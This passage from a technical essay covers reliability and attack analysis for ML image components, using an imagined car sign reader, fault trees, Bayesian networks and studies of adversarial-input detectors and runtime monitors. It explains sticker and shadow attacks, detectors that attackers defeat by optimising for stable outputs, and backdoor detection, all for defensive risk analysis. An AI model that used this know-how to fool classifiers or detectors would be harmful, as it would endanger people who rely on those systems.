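λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the component gets an input from that cell wrong.

Suppose, with new invented figures, that a sign reader has only three cells:

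| Cell | Share of signs | Error rate in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| Slanting shadow | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The natural error rate is the sum of the contributions, 0.00158. An attacker who can cast a slanting shadow on any sign can always choose the third cell and succeeds half the time, which is more than 300 times the natural error rate. If engineers cut the error rate in rain from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the natural error rate falls to about 0.0007, but this attacker still succeeds half the time.

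The error rates of the cells are more useful than their weighted sum when conditions change. If slanting shadows fall on 1 sign in 100 in winter, at the expense of clear views, the same cell rates give a natural error rate of about 0.006. For attacks, the analyst can replace the road's weights with the attacker's. If aᵢ is the share of attempts that put the image in cell i, then

attack success rate = a₁ × λ₁ + a₂ × λ₂ + … + aₘ × λₘ.

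This formula assumes that the attacker can choose a cell but has to take whatever image turns up in it. An attacker who can also choose among the images in a cell may succeed far more often.

### The method on real components

Dong and colleagues choose the cells, estimate each cell's weight from data about the inputs, test random inputs from each cell, and then add up the results with an allowance for uncertainty.

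The choice of cell size relies on the observation that, in standard image collections, images with different correct labels are always at least some minimum distance apart. If the cells are small enough, all the images in a cell have the same correct label, and one labelled photograph is enough to establish it. As a precaution, a cell that turns out to contain photographs with different labels counts as always wrong.

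For the many cells that contain no labelled photograph, Dong and colleagues take the component's most frequent answer as the right one, which can hide serious errors. If a cell contains images of stickered signs that show 30, and the car reads 90% of them as 80, the method treats 80 as the right answer and records an error rate of 10% instead of 90%. They acknowledge the problem of regions where a component performs very badly, and suggest finding ways to detect these regions or paying people to label more images.

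The method was first tried on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company, in which a classifier labels points in a square. With the square divided into 250 × 250 cells, the weighted sum was 0.49%, while the plain average over the cells was 0.30%. The weighted sum was higher because errors were concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where points were also common.

However, the classifier's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8%. If those points represented normal use, 1.8% would be a fair estimate of λ, but the method's figure is just over a quarter of that. The vote in cells without data may explain part of the difference. An engineer who gets two estimates this far apart should find out why before entering the lower one in a fault tree.

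Photographs have far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second neural network to compress each photograph into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated how common each compressed image was, and tested a sample of cells around real photographs. Their results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) also differ greatly from ordinary test error:

| Network | Ordinary test error | Estimated λ |
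|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the ordinary test error but cut the estimated λ by more than two thirds. An ordinary test uses each photograph once, unaltered, while the cell method also tests copies in which each pixel value may differ by up to a tenth of the full scale. The estimate is therefore a natural error rate only if the camera produces images like these copies.

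The method has also been tested in several case studies. In one, a wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 98.8% to 80.1%, and to 52.0% for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues use this case to warn that adversarial training can make a component less reliable if it lowers accuracy too much. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the same score fell only from 91.7% to 85.4%, and adversarial training improved the estimated reliability. In a third study, of a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe Covid-19 will be in cancer patients, the method agreed with a plain estimate from 100,000 random samples.

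Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions, each of which could fail for the car:

| Assumption | How it might fail for the car |
|---|---|
| Images with different right labels are a minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | A distant 30 and a distant 80 may differ in only a few pixels |
| The collected images represent ordinary use | Engineers often collect equal numbers of common and rare signs |
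| All images in a small enough cell have the same right label | The estimated minimum distance may be too large |
| The component does better than random guessing in every cell | It may misread nearly every sign with a certain sticker |
| All images within a cell are equally likely | Weather and lenses produce some alterations more often than others |
| The estimates for weights and error rates are independent of one another | All the weights come from the same photographs |
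| If engineers test only a sample of cells, the choice of sample is the main source of uncertainty | The estimated weights may be further from the truth |

The independence assumption can make an estimate look very precise. In the Siemens example, the 97.5% upper bound was only 0.2% above the estimate, because independent mistakes in 62,500 cells largely cancel out. A flaw in the data that pushed many weights in the same direction would not cancel out.

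### Tests without a single error

Engineers can avoid cells altogether by driving past n signs and counting the errors. If the tests are independent, a reader with natural error rate λ gets through them without an error with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives

λ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 signs without an error, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the natural error rate is below 0.001, because a sign reader with that rate or higher would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors. Statisticians call this calculation, 3 divided by the number of error-free trials, the rule of three. For the aircraft sign detector that Pai describes, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign would require about 15,000 signs without a miss, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight.

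Such a test provides very little evidence about rare cells. In the three-cell example, 3,000 signs include about three with a slanting shadow. If the model reads all three correctly, that supports only the claim that its error rate in that cell is below 63%.

The reader can be easy to attack even when the claim about its natural error rate is true. Suppose engineers remove every error from the first two cells but not the third. The natural error rate is now 0.0005, and the reader has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If it passes, the engineers correctly report a rate below 0.001, but the attacker with the cardboard still succeeds half the time.

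Engineers need about 300 correct readings of shadowed signs to show that the error rate in the third cell is below 1%. They would have to drive past about 300,000 signs on ordinary roads to collect that many, but they need only 300 if they cast the shadows themselves with cardboard.

The limit also depends on whether the test inputs are independent. If 3,000 video frames show only 100 different signs, the test may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which support a limit of 3% instead of 0.1%. Dong and colleagues keep inputs roughly independent by counting only the image in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise.

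The result also applies only to the tested version of the reader. After an update, the car may misread a sign it used to read correctly, so the 3,000 earlier successes no longer support the same claim.

### Two hypotheses about the reader

The rule of three does not change the estimate for the attack leaf. Natural errors are evidence about attacks only if the analyst believes that a reader's natural error rate tends to be related to how well it resists attack.

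Suppose the analyst considers two possibilities equally likely. A sturdy reader has a natural error rate of 0.001 and loses to 30% of attacks. A fragile one has a natural error rate of 0.002 and loses to 90%. Before any tests, the expected attack success rate is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60.

The engineer then drives past 2,000 signs and finds two errors. A sturdy reader would produce exactly two errors with probability 0.271, and a fragile one with probability 0.146. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the reader is sturdy rises from 0.5 to

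0.271 / (0.271 + 0.146) = 0.65.

The expected attack success rate falls to

0.65 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.51.

Now suppose that resistance to attack comes at the expense of ordinary accuracy, so the sturdy reader has the natural error rate of 0.002 and the fragile one 0.001. The same two errors make the fragile reader more likely, and the expected attack success rate rises to

0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.69.

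Other test results also move the two estimates in opposite directions:

| Errors in 2,000 signs | Expected attack success if sturdy readers make fewer natural errors | Expected attack success if sturdy readers make more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

A perfect test drive is therefore either reassuring or alarming, depending on an assumption that an analyst cannot check with the test drive. Comparisons between existing models and comparisons between training methods give conflicting evidence, so the analyst will rarely be certain which column applies.

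An analyst who gives the first column a probability of 3/4 should take the weighted average of the two columns. With two errors, the average is about 0.56, only slightly below the original 0.60. If both columns are equally likely, the average stays at 0.60 regardless of the test drive's result.

More driving does not remove this uncertainty. Suppose the engineer drives so far that the natural error rate is beyond doubt 0.001. With a probability of 3/4 for the first column, the expected attack success rate is then

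0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45,

and it stays there however many more signs the car passes.

### Two leaves with one unknown

The analyst doesn't know whether the car has a sturdy reader or a fragile one, so evidence about one leaf can change the estimate for the other. Nuclear risk analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi explains in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* that it arises between identical or similar components because analysts may use the same data to estimate each one's failure probability. If the shared data make one valve look too reliable, they do the same for all similar valves.

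The main US guidance is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It includes this correlation in the calculation of overall risk and gives an example of what happens when analysts leave it out. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has published complementary guidance that also covers the correlation.

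Drouin and colleagues distinguish the randomness of events from uncertainty about the risk model itself, which they divide into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. All three occur in the car example. The reader's natural error rate is an uncertain parameter. Not knowing whether sturdy readers make more or fewer natural errors is model uncertainty. An attack method that nobody has thought of would make the tree incomplete.

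The correlation changes the result of an AND gate even if the events themselves are independent. Suppose a system fails if two identical valves both fail, and each valve's failure probability is either 0.01 or 0.03, with equal odds. The average is 0.02, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.0004. But both valves have the same unknown probability, so the expected probability that both fail is

(0.01² + 0.03²) / 2 = 0.0005,

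which is 25% higher. In general, for two uncertain probabilities p and q,

average of (p × q) = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q.

The covariance is positive if p and q tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

For identical valves, the analyst knows that the covariance is positive. For accidents and attacks, it could have either sign. Suppose the car accelerates only if two signs in a row seem to show a higher limit. An attacker puts stickers on the first sign, and the second misreading has to happen by accident. With average rates of 0.6 and 0.0015, an ordinary tree gives a probability of 0.0009 that both misreadings occur. If sturdy readers make fewer natural errors, the right figure is

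(0.3 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.002) / 2 = 0.00105.

If they make more, it is

(0.3 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.001) / 2 = 0.00075.

An OR gate behaves differently. For rare events, the probability is roughly the sum of its inputs, and the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts are linked. The link does affect how far the total could be from its average. In a district where vandals attack one sign in a thousand, the natural and deliberate misreadings together would have these probabilities per sign:

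| Link | Possible totals, all equally likely within a row | Average | Chance that the total is above 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy readers make fewer natural errors | 0.0013, 0.0029 | 0.0021 | 50% |
| No link | 0.0013, 0.0019, 0.0023, 0.0029 | 0.0021 | 25% |
| Sturdy readers make more natural errors | 0.0019, 0.0023 | 0.0021 | 0% |

An analyst needs to account for the link at this gate to show that the reader probably stays below 0.0025, but can ignore it when reporting only an average.

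### A network that connects the leaves

A Bayesian network can represent the unknown type of reader as a node, with arrows to nodes for a natural misreading, a successful attack, and the results of road tests and attack tests. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

When the analyst enters a test result of two errors in 2,000 signs, the software updates its estimate of the reader's type and then every estimate that depends on it. If sturdy readers make fewer natural errors, the estimated rate of natural errors falls from 0.0015 to 0.00135 and that of successful attacks from 0.60 to 0.51, even though the test involved no attacks.

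A plain fault tree can't do this because its two leaves aren't connected. The analyst can enter 0.00135 and 0.51 by hand, but the tree still treats the leaves as independent. For the car that needs two misreadings in a row, the tree would give about 0.0007, while the network gives about 0.0008.

To get the right answer from a tree, the analyst can calculate it once for a sturdy reader and once for a fragile one, then average the two results, weighted by the probability of each kind of reader. If a parameter can take many values, software can draw one at random for each run, as long as every leaf that depends on the parameter uses that same value. Calculating each case separately works well for one or two shared unknowns, but ten yes-or-no unknowns would require up to 1,024 calculations.

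Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows of such a network and to take the numbers from data, because experts understand causes better than they judge probabilities. But for the sign reader, the experts would also need evidence for the table that links the type of reader to attacks. If nobody has such evidence, the table is a guess, and the network's results depend on that guess even if the calculations are correct.

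A causal network can also help distinguish conditions in which errors are rare from changes that would reduce them. Gansch and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on a camera that detects objects. Detection is better in bright images, but only because sunny weather causes both, and extra brightness by itself makes detection slightly worse. Brightening the images based on the correlation would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while using the causal network to choose medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

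Suppose engineers collect every sign that the car misread, train the sign reader on those signs, and drive the same route again. The car now makes no errors. This would be some evidence of robustness if the reader had never seen the route, but it is much weaker evidence after training on the signs it misread. The analyst therefore has little reason to lower the number on the attack leaf.

### What attack tests must add

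An attack test can separate the two hypotheses much faster than a test drive. A sturdy reader withstands an attack with probability 0.7, and a fragile one with probability 0.1. After a single failed attack, the probability that the reader is sturdy rises from 0.5 to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875,

and the expected attack success rate falls from 0.60 to about 0.38. Two thousand signs without a natural error would have almost the same effect, but only if sturdy readers make fewer natural errors. The attack test needs no such assumption.

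If the analyst assumes a link, the attack test also changes the estimate for the natural leaf. Suppose sturdy readers make fewer natural errors. The expected natural error rate then falls from 0.0015 to about 0.0011 if one attack fails, or rises to 0.00175 if it succeeds. Engineers will usually prefer to measure natural errors directly, but this indirect evidence can help with a new reader that has not yet been on the road.

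With more attack tests, two hypotheses become too few. Suppose 12 out of 20 independent attacks succeed. Neither hypothesis fits this result well, since about 6 attacks should succeed against the sturdy reader and about 18 against the fragile one. Bayes' theorem still divides all the probability between them, making the sturdy reader about 11 times as likely as the fragile one. The expected attack success rate falls to 0.35, although 60% of the attacks succeeded. An analyst who instead begins with every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely gets an expected rate of (12 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 0.59.

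Testers must also search deliberately for errors, because random inputs can make a component look much safer than it is. Dong and colleagues compared their method with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest input change that makes a network wrong. For the ordinary MNIST network, they estimated λ at 0.047%, using cells with a radius of 0.3. But DeepFool found errors at an average distance of 0.198. Many of the cells must therefore have contained errors that the random samples almost never hit. Adversarial training raised the average distance to 0.514, outside the cells, while the estimated λ, already small, fell to 0.018%.

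The same could be true of the three-cell reader. Its first cell has an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which looks safe if the attacker has to take a random image. But an attacker who can search within the cell needs only one image that the reader gets wrong and a way to put it in front of the camera. The formula with attackers' weights therefore needs a different success rate for each cell, measured by testers who search as hard as a real attacker would.

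The rule of three also applies to attacks. If 30 independent attacks all fail, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that such attacks succeed less than 10% of the time. Thirty attempts with the same sticker on the same sign would support a much weaker claim because they aren't independent. Failed sticker attacks also provide little evidence about other methods, such as covering the sign with cardboard.

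## After an error, can one tell which cause was at work?

When a car's log shows that it misread a sign, an engineer has to decide which leaf of the tree the error belongs to. The decision affects the estimates for both leaves, because analysts base each one partly on the errors counted towards it. It also affects the repair. If snow covered the sign, the engineer can retrain the sign reader on snowy signs or wait for a thaw, but if somebody put a sticker on it, cleaning the sign may help only until that person adds another.

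People may not ask whether an error came from an accident or an attack. *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems* (Chockalingam, 2020) reports that operators of automated water infrastructure typically assume a technical failure and respond accordingly.

### The probability of an attack, given an error

How reasonable that assumption is depends on how common the two causes are. If N is a natural misreading and A is one caused by an attack, Bayes' theorem gives

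P(attack | misreading) = P(A) / (P(N) + P(A)),

ignoring the negligible chance that both happen at the same sign. With the invented figures for the original sign reader, this is

0.0000005 / (0.001 + 0.0000005) ≈ 0.05%,

or about one misreading in 2,000. After retraining cuts natural misreadings to 1 in 100,000 signs, it is

0.0000005 / (0.00001 + 0.0000005) ≈ 4.8%,

or one in 21. Attacks are exactly as frequent as before, but any remaining misreading is about 95 times more likely to be the result of one. An engineer who learned from years of experience that misreadings are always due to the weather should therefore reconsider after a successful retraining.

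The probability also depends on which errors reach the log. Suppose that the attacker chooses signs missing from the stored map, so that the map check never corrects a misreading caused by an attack. A log that records only cases of speeding then contains a much larger share of attacks:

| Share of attacks among | Original reader | Retrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| All misreadings | 0.05% | 4.8% |
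| Misreadings that made the car speed | 4.8% | 83% |

Further evidence can change these probabilities. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds of attack after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | natural error).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an inspector finds a sticker on the sign. Inspectors find one after half of all attacks and after 1 in 100 natural misreadings (both figures are invented), since people also put stickers on signs for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is therefore 50. For the original reader, the sticker raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 40, which is a probability of only 2.4%. For the retrained reader, it raises the probability to 71%.

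### Wrong water levels at a floodgate

*Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to floodgates in the Netherlands. A sensor reports the water level to a control system that operates the gate. If the reported level is wrong, the gate may close and delay cargo ships, or open and cause a flood. Replacing the sensor solves the problem if it was faulty, but if somebody manipulated it, the attacker can still get in the same way.

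The network's central node is the main cause of the wrong measurements, which is either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure. Eight contributory factors point to this node, and it points to nine observations that an operator can make once the problem has appeared:

| Part of the network | Contents |
|---|---|
| Factors favouring an attack | Easy physical access, easy network access, software in the sensor, no firmware updates, no check on the integrity of the sensor's data |
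| Factors favouring a technical failure | Poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, a location exposed to severe weather, ships or biological fouling |
| Observations | A second sensor is also wrong, the measurements changed suddenly, network traffic is suspicious, other components behave abnormally, the sensor has no power, its cable has deteriorated, there is interference along the cable, cleaning the sensor helps, recalibrating it helps |

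Chockalingam and colleagues had no data from which to calculate probabilities. Experts in the Dutch water sector reported few or no cyberattacks on their infrastructure, and the records of attacks and failures were too sensitive to share. They therefore built the network entirely from expert judgement. A workshop with five experts and a questionnaire with nine usable responses produced 14 factors, which have 16,384 possible combinations. Grouping related factors reduced them to eight, with 256 combinations.

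Nobody could sensibly estimate 256 probabilities by hand, so the researchers used a formula called a DeMorgan model, which needs only nine numbers:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)…(1 − v₅)] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃).

Each of v₁ to v₅ is the probability that the cause is an attack if only the corresponding attack factor is present. The extra number v₀ accounts for attacks that none of the listed factors explains. Each d is the probability that a failure factor makes the cause a technical failure after all. Factors that are absent drop out of the formula.

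Ten experts supplied the numbers, five at a workshop and five through an online questionnaire. The workshop experts marked their answers individually on a scale labelled with numbers and words, then discussed their reasons. The moderator did not ask them to agree. The researchers averaged the answers with equal weights, leaving out missing and invalid ones. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks*, explain that reducing the experts' workload should make their answers more reliable.

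The published results include these probabilities for a sensor with all five attack factors:

| Failure factors also present | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| No shielding | 0.38 |
| Poor maintenance | 0.24 |
| Exposed location | 0.24 |
| All three | 0.02 |

According to these figures, poor maintenance and an exposed location each multiply the probability of an attack by about 0.25, and missing shielding multiplies it by about 0.39. All three together reduce the probability from 0.97 to about 0.02 (0.97 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.39).

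A probability of 0.97 before any observations looks far too high for a sector with few or no known attacks. The formula can produce such a value from moderate answers. If each of five factors gave an attack a probability of 50%, the combined probability would be 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. The experts were also told to assume a substantial threat level, which may have raised their answers. Easy access makes an attack possible, but it doesn't show that anybody is attempting one. Someone with a ladder could put a sticker on most road signs, yet in the car example attacks cause only one misreading in 2,000.

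Chockalingam and colleagues illustrate the network with two scenarios. Both begin when an operator notices that the sensor's reading differs from that of a physical water-level scale. In one, the sensor and its cable are hard to reach but poorly maintained, and the location is prone to fouling. The cable has deteriorated, and cleaning the sensor restores correct measurements. The network gives a technical failure as the most likely cause. In the other, the equipment is well maintained and in a sheltered location, but an outsider could easily reach it, and a second sensor is also wrong. The most likely cause is then an attack, according to the network.

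Suppose, with invented figures, that a second sensor is also wrong in 60% of attacks and 10% of technical failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. If the second sensor is wrong, an operator who starts from the table's 0.24 raises the probability of an attack to 65%, while one who starts from 0.02 raises it to 11%. The diagnosis can therefore depend on the experts' starting values.

Five experts reviewed the diagram and asked for no changes, but nobody has checked its diagnoses against real attacks and failures. The researchers had no access to a working floodgate or a suitable test facility. The scenarios show that the network responds sensibly to clear evidence, but not that it is usually right. Chockalingam and colleagues do not say how much confidence an operator should have in its results. They offer the diagram as a starting point for other countries and industries, but consider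 the probabilities valid only for one type of Dutch floodgate at one threat level.

### From a water sensor to a sign reader

A carmaker could reuse the three-part structure. Contributory factors might include a sign's height, its distance from a footpath and the condition of its paint. Useful observations would include a photograph of the sign, when the errors began and the cars' readings of nearby signs. If fifty cars misread one sign from Tuesday onwards but read the next ten correctly, snow is an unlikely explanation.

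Some of the floodgate observations would be misleading for a sign reader. Two water sensors seldom fail together by accident, so a second wrong sensor suggests an attack. But two cameras running the same sign reader will often make the same mistake whether snow or a sticker is on the sign, so their agreement is weak evidence of either cause. Cleaning a water sensor can show that fouling caused the error, but cleaning a road sign removes both mud and stickers, so the cleaner would have to note which was there. Replacing the reader with an identical copy would not help either, because the copy has the same error set.

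The central node would also need more than two states, because some errors are part attack and part accident. For example, an ordinary inspection sticker might trigger a weakness that an attacker planted. An analyst could instead use one node for the weakness and another for the trigger.

Even a perfect analysis of the image of the faded 30 sign could not show whether the error was an accident or an attack, because a car that passes by chance and a car that somebody deliberately sent there can record identical images. The likelihood ratio of anything computed from the image alone is then exactly 1. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of who chose the route.

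### Detectors that look at the input

Many researchers have nevertheless tried to recognise adversarial inputs from the image itself or the network's response to it. They often report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports values from 0.88 to 0.98 for four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Such figures normally come from comparing attacked images with clean ones, most of which the classifier gets right. An engineer investigating a misreading needs to compare attacked images with natural errors instead. Natural errors may also look unusual, so a detector that does well against clean images could do much worse in this comparison.

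*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) comes closer to comparing accidents with attacks, because it tests whether a detector mistakes ordinary image damage for an attack. It reports an AUROC of 0.99 and accuracy of 96.43% on images with Gaussian noise. The collection of damaged images also includes snow, frost and fog, which matter more for a car, but the reported figures are for noise.

Other detectors have raised false alarms on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a method that modifies an image in controlled ways and observes how several deepfake detectors respond. It recognised altered deepfakes with an AUROC of up to 0.981 and raised false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of unaltered ones. But it raised a false alarm on almost every real image saved as a low-quality JPEG. A detector's false-alarm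 rate, like a natural error rate, depends on the mix of inputs. In particle physics, *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on simulated events labelled some real, unaltered events as adversarial.

Even a low false-alarm rate may be too high when attacks are rare. The noise test's precision and recall imply that the detector recognises about 96% of attacks and raises false alarms on about 3% of other images, if the test used equal numbers of each. Suppose that a detector for road signs did equally well on natural errors. Per million signs, the results would be:

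| Images the detector examines | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs | 30,000 | 0.96 | 0.003% |
| Misreadings by the original reader | 30 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Misreadings by the retrained reader | 0.3 | 0.48 | 62% |

With the original reader, more than 98% of the alarms about misreadings are false, because the detector flags 30 of a thousand natural errors and, on average, only half an attack. With the retrained reader, most alarms are correct, although the detector hasn't changed.

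Attackers can also target the detector. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a score that measures how stable a network's prediction is when the image changes slightly. Against attacks that ignored the detector, the score had an AUROC of 0.83 when each pixel value could change by at most 2/255, and 0.73 at 8/255. The network's confidence detected these attacks less well than guessing would, with an AUROC as low as 0.02, because the attacks produced very high confidence in the wrong label.

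When the attacker also optimized for a stable answer, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09 at 4/255 and 0.05 at 8/255, because the attacked images were now more stable than the clean ones. An engineer could flag unusually stable answers instead, but would then miss the original attack. However, the attack fooled the classifier much less often as the attacker put more weight on stability.

Some methods examine a batch of inputs instead of a single one. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch with a reference set of clean images. It repeatedly shuffles the two sets together to see what differences chance alone would produce, and raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than nearly all of those. This controls the rate of false alarms as long as unattacked images resemble the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects changes in the inputs, not attacks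 as such, so harmless changes can also raise alarms. They report detecting practically every attacked batch at an attack limit of 4/255, even with 10 images per batch.

The experiments include batches in which only 20% of the images were adversarial. But only about 2.5% of batches of 50 misreadings by the car's original reader would contain an attack, and those would usually contain just one. The method could be more useful if engineers grouped the images by sign, because a sticker would affect every image in the group taken after somebody put it up.

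Some detectors do not try to separate the causes. *TASTE* (2026) tests its detector on both natural corruptions and attacks, treating them as different kinds of shift from the training data. A car could use such a detector to decide when to stop trusting the sign reader, but an engineer could not tell from an alarm which leaf to update.

The same confusion can arise over whether a weakness was planted. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises the concern that a tool for finding planted backdoors may react to natural vulnerabilities in a clean model. An engineer could then accuse a data supplier of sabotage when the training photographs just happened to contain a misleading pattern.

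### What a runtime monitor can establish

A monitor that follows a whole system has more evidence than an image detector. *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher, 2022) attaches an observable event to each node of an attack-fault tree below the top event. Software then checks for the sequence of events that makes up each branch.

Their example is a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear facility. If it measures a radiation level of 250 or more, it should leave for the entrance within ten seconds. In one test, the rover's next movement command arrived about 14 seconds after such a reading, and the monitor reported a fault. In another, the destination that reached the route planner differed from the one in the original command, and the monitor reported an attack.

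The monitor correctly detected the changed destination, but the tree supplied the label "attack". A software bug could also change a destination between two programs. Cardoso and colleagues agree with earlier work on drones that runtime events alone cannot identify an attack, because faulty hardware or software may produce the same events. Somebody has to examine the system's behaviour in depth afterwards.

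A log entry from the sign reader such as "read 80, map shows 30" fits snow and stickers equally well. A later investigation would have little chance of finding the cause unless the car had saved the image, location and time. Engineers might also need to compare records from different parts of the system. Chockalingam and colleagues cite interviews that led other researchers to recommend doing this in industrial plants by combining data from the network with data from the physical process.

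### How wrong attributions change both leaves

Suppose that engineers wrongly record a share a of the attacks as natural errors, and a share b of the natural errors as attacks. The log then gives these rates:

- natural leaf: (1 − b) × P(N) + a × P(A)
- attack leaf: (1 − a) × P(A) + b × P(N)

The consequences for the two leaves are very unequal. Per million signs, the log would show on average:

| How engineers assign the causes | Original reader: natural | Original reader: attack | Retrained reader: natural | Retrained reader: attack |
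|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Every error counts as natural | 1,000.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 1% of natural errors count as attacks | 990 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 0.6 |
| By the detector with 3% false alarms | 970 | 30.5 | 9.7 | 0.8 |

The natural leaf is never wrong by more than 5%. The attack leaf can fall to zero or become 61 times too high.

An analyst who knew the detector's error rates exactly could correct for them. With the original reader, about 30 of the 30.5 alarms per million signs should be false. But if the false-alarm rate were 3.1% instead of 3%, there would be one more false alarm, twice the number of attacks the analyst is trying to count. Chance variation in the number of false alarms would be even larger.

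These mistakes can reinforce themselves. If engineers assume that every misreading is natural, the log contains no attacks, and the analyst lowers the estimated attack frequency. This makes the next misreading seem even less worth investigating. Conversely, if 1% of natural errors are wrongly logged as attacks, attacks appear to make up about 1% of the original reader's misreadings instead of 0.05%. Engineers who then expect more attacks may classify more doubtful cases as attacks.

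A wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong repair. An engineer who mistakes a sticker attack for dirt may have the sign cleaned and never look for other altered signs nearby. If a shadow caused the error but the engineer blames vandals, they may remove a harmless sticker and leave the sign reader vulnerable to shadows.

Engineers can break the cycle by thoroughly investigating a random sample of misreadings, regardless of how suspicious they look. To have a 95% chance of including at least one attack, they would need to investigate about 6,000 misreadings by the original reader, but only about 62 by the retrained one. Some investigations will not identify a cause, and the log should record those causes as unknown. If 5 of the 62 remained unknown and the rest were natural, attacks could account for between 0% and 8% of the sample. The analyst would then give the attack leaf a range from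 zero to about 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ per sign, and widen it because the sample is small.
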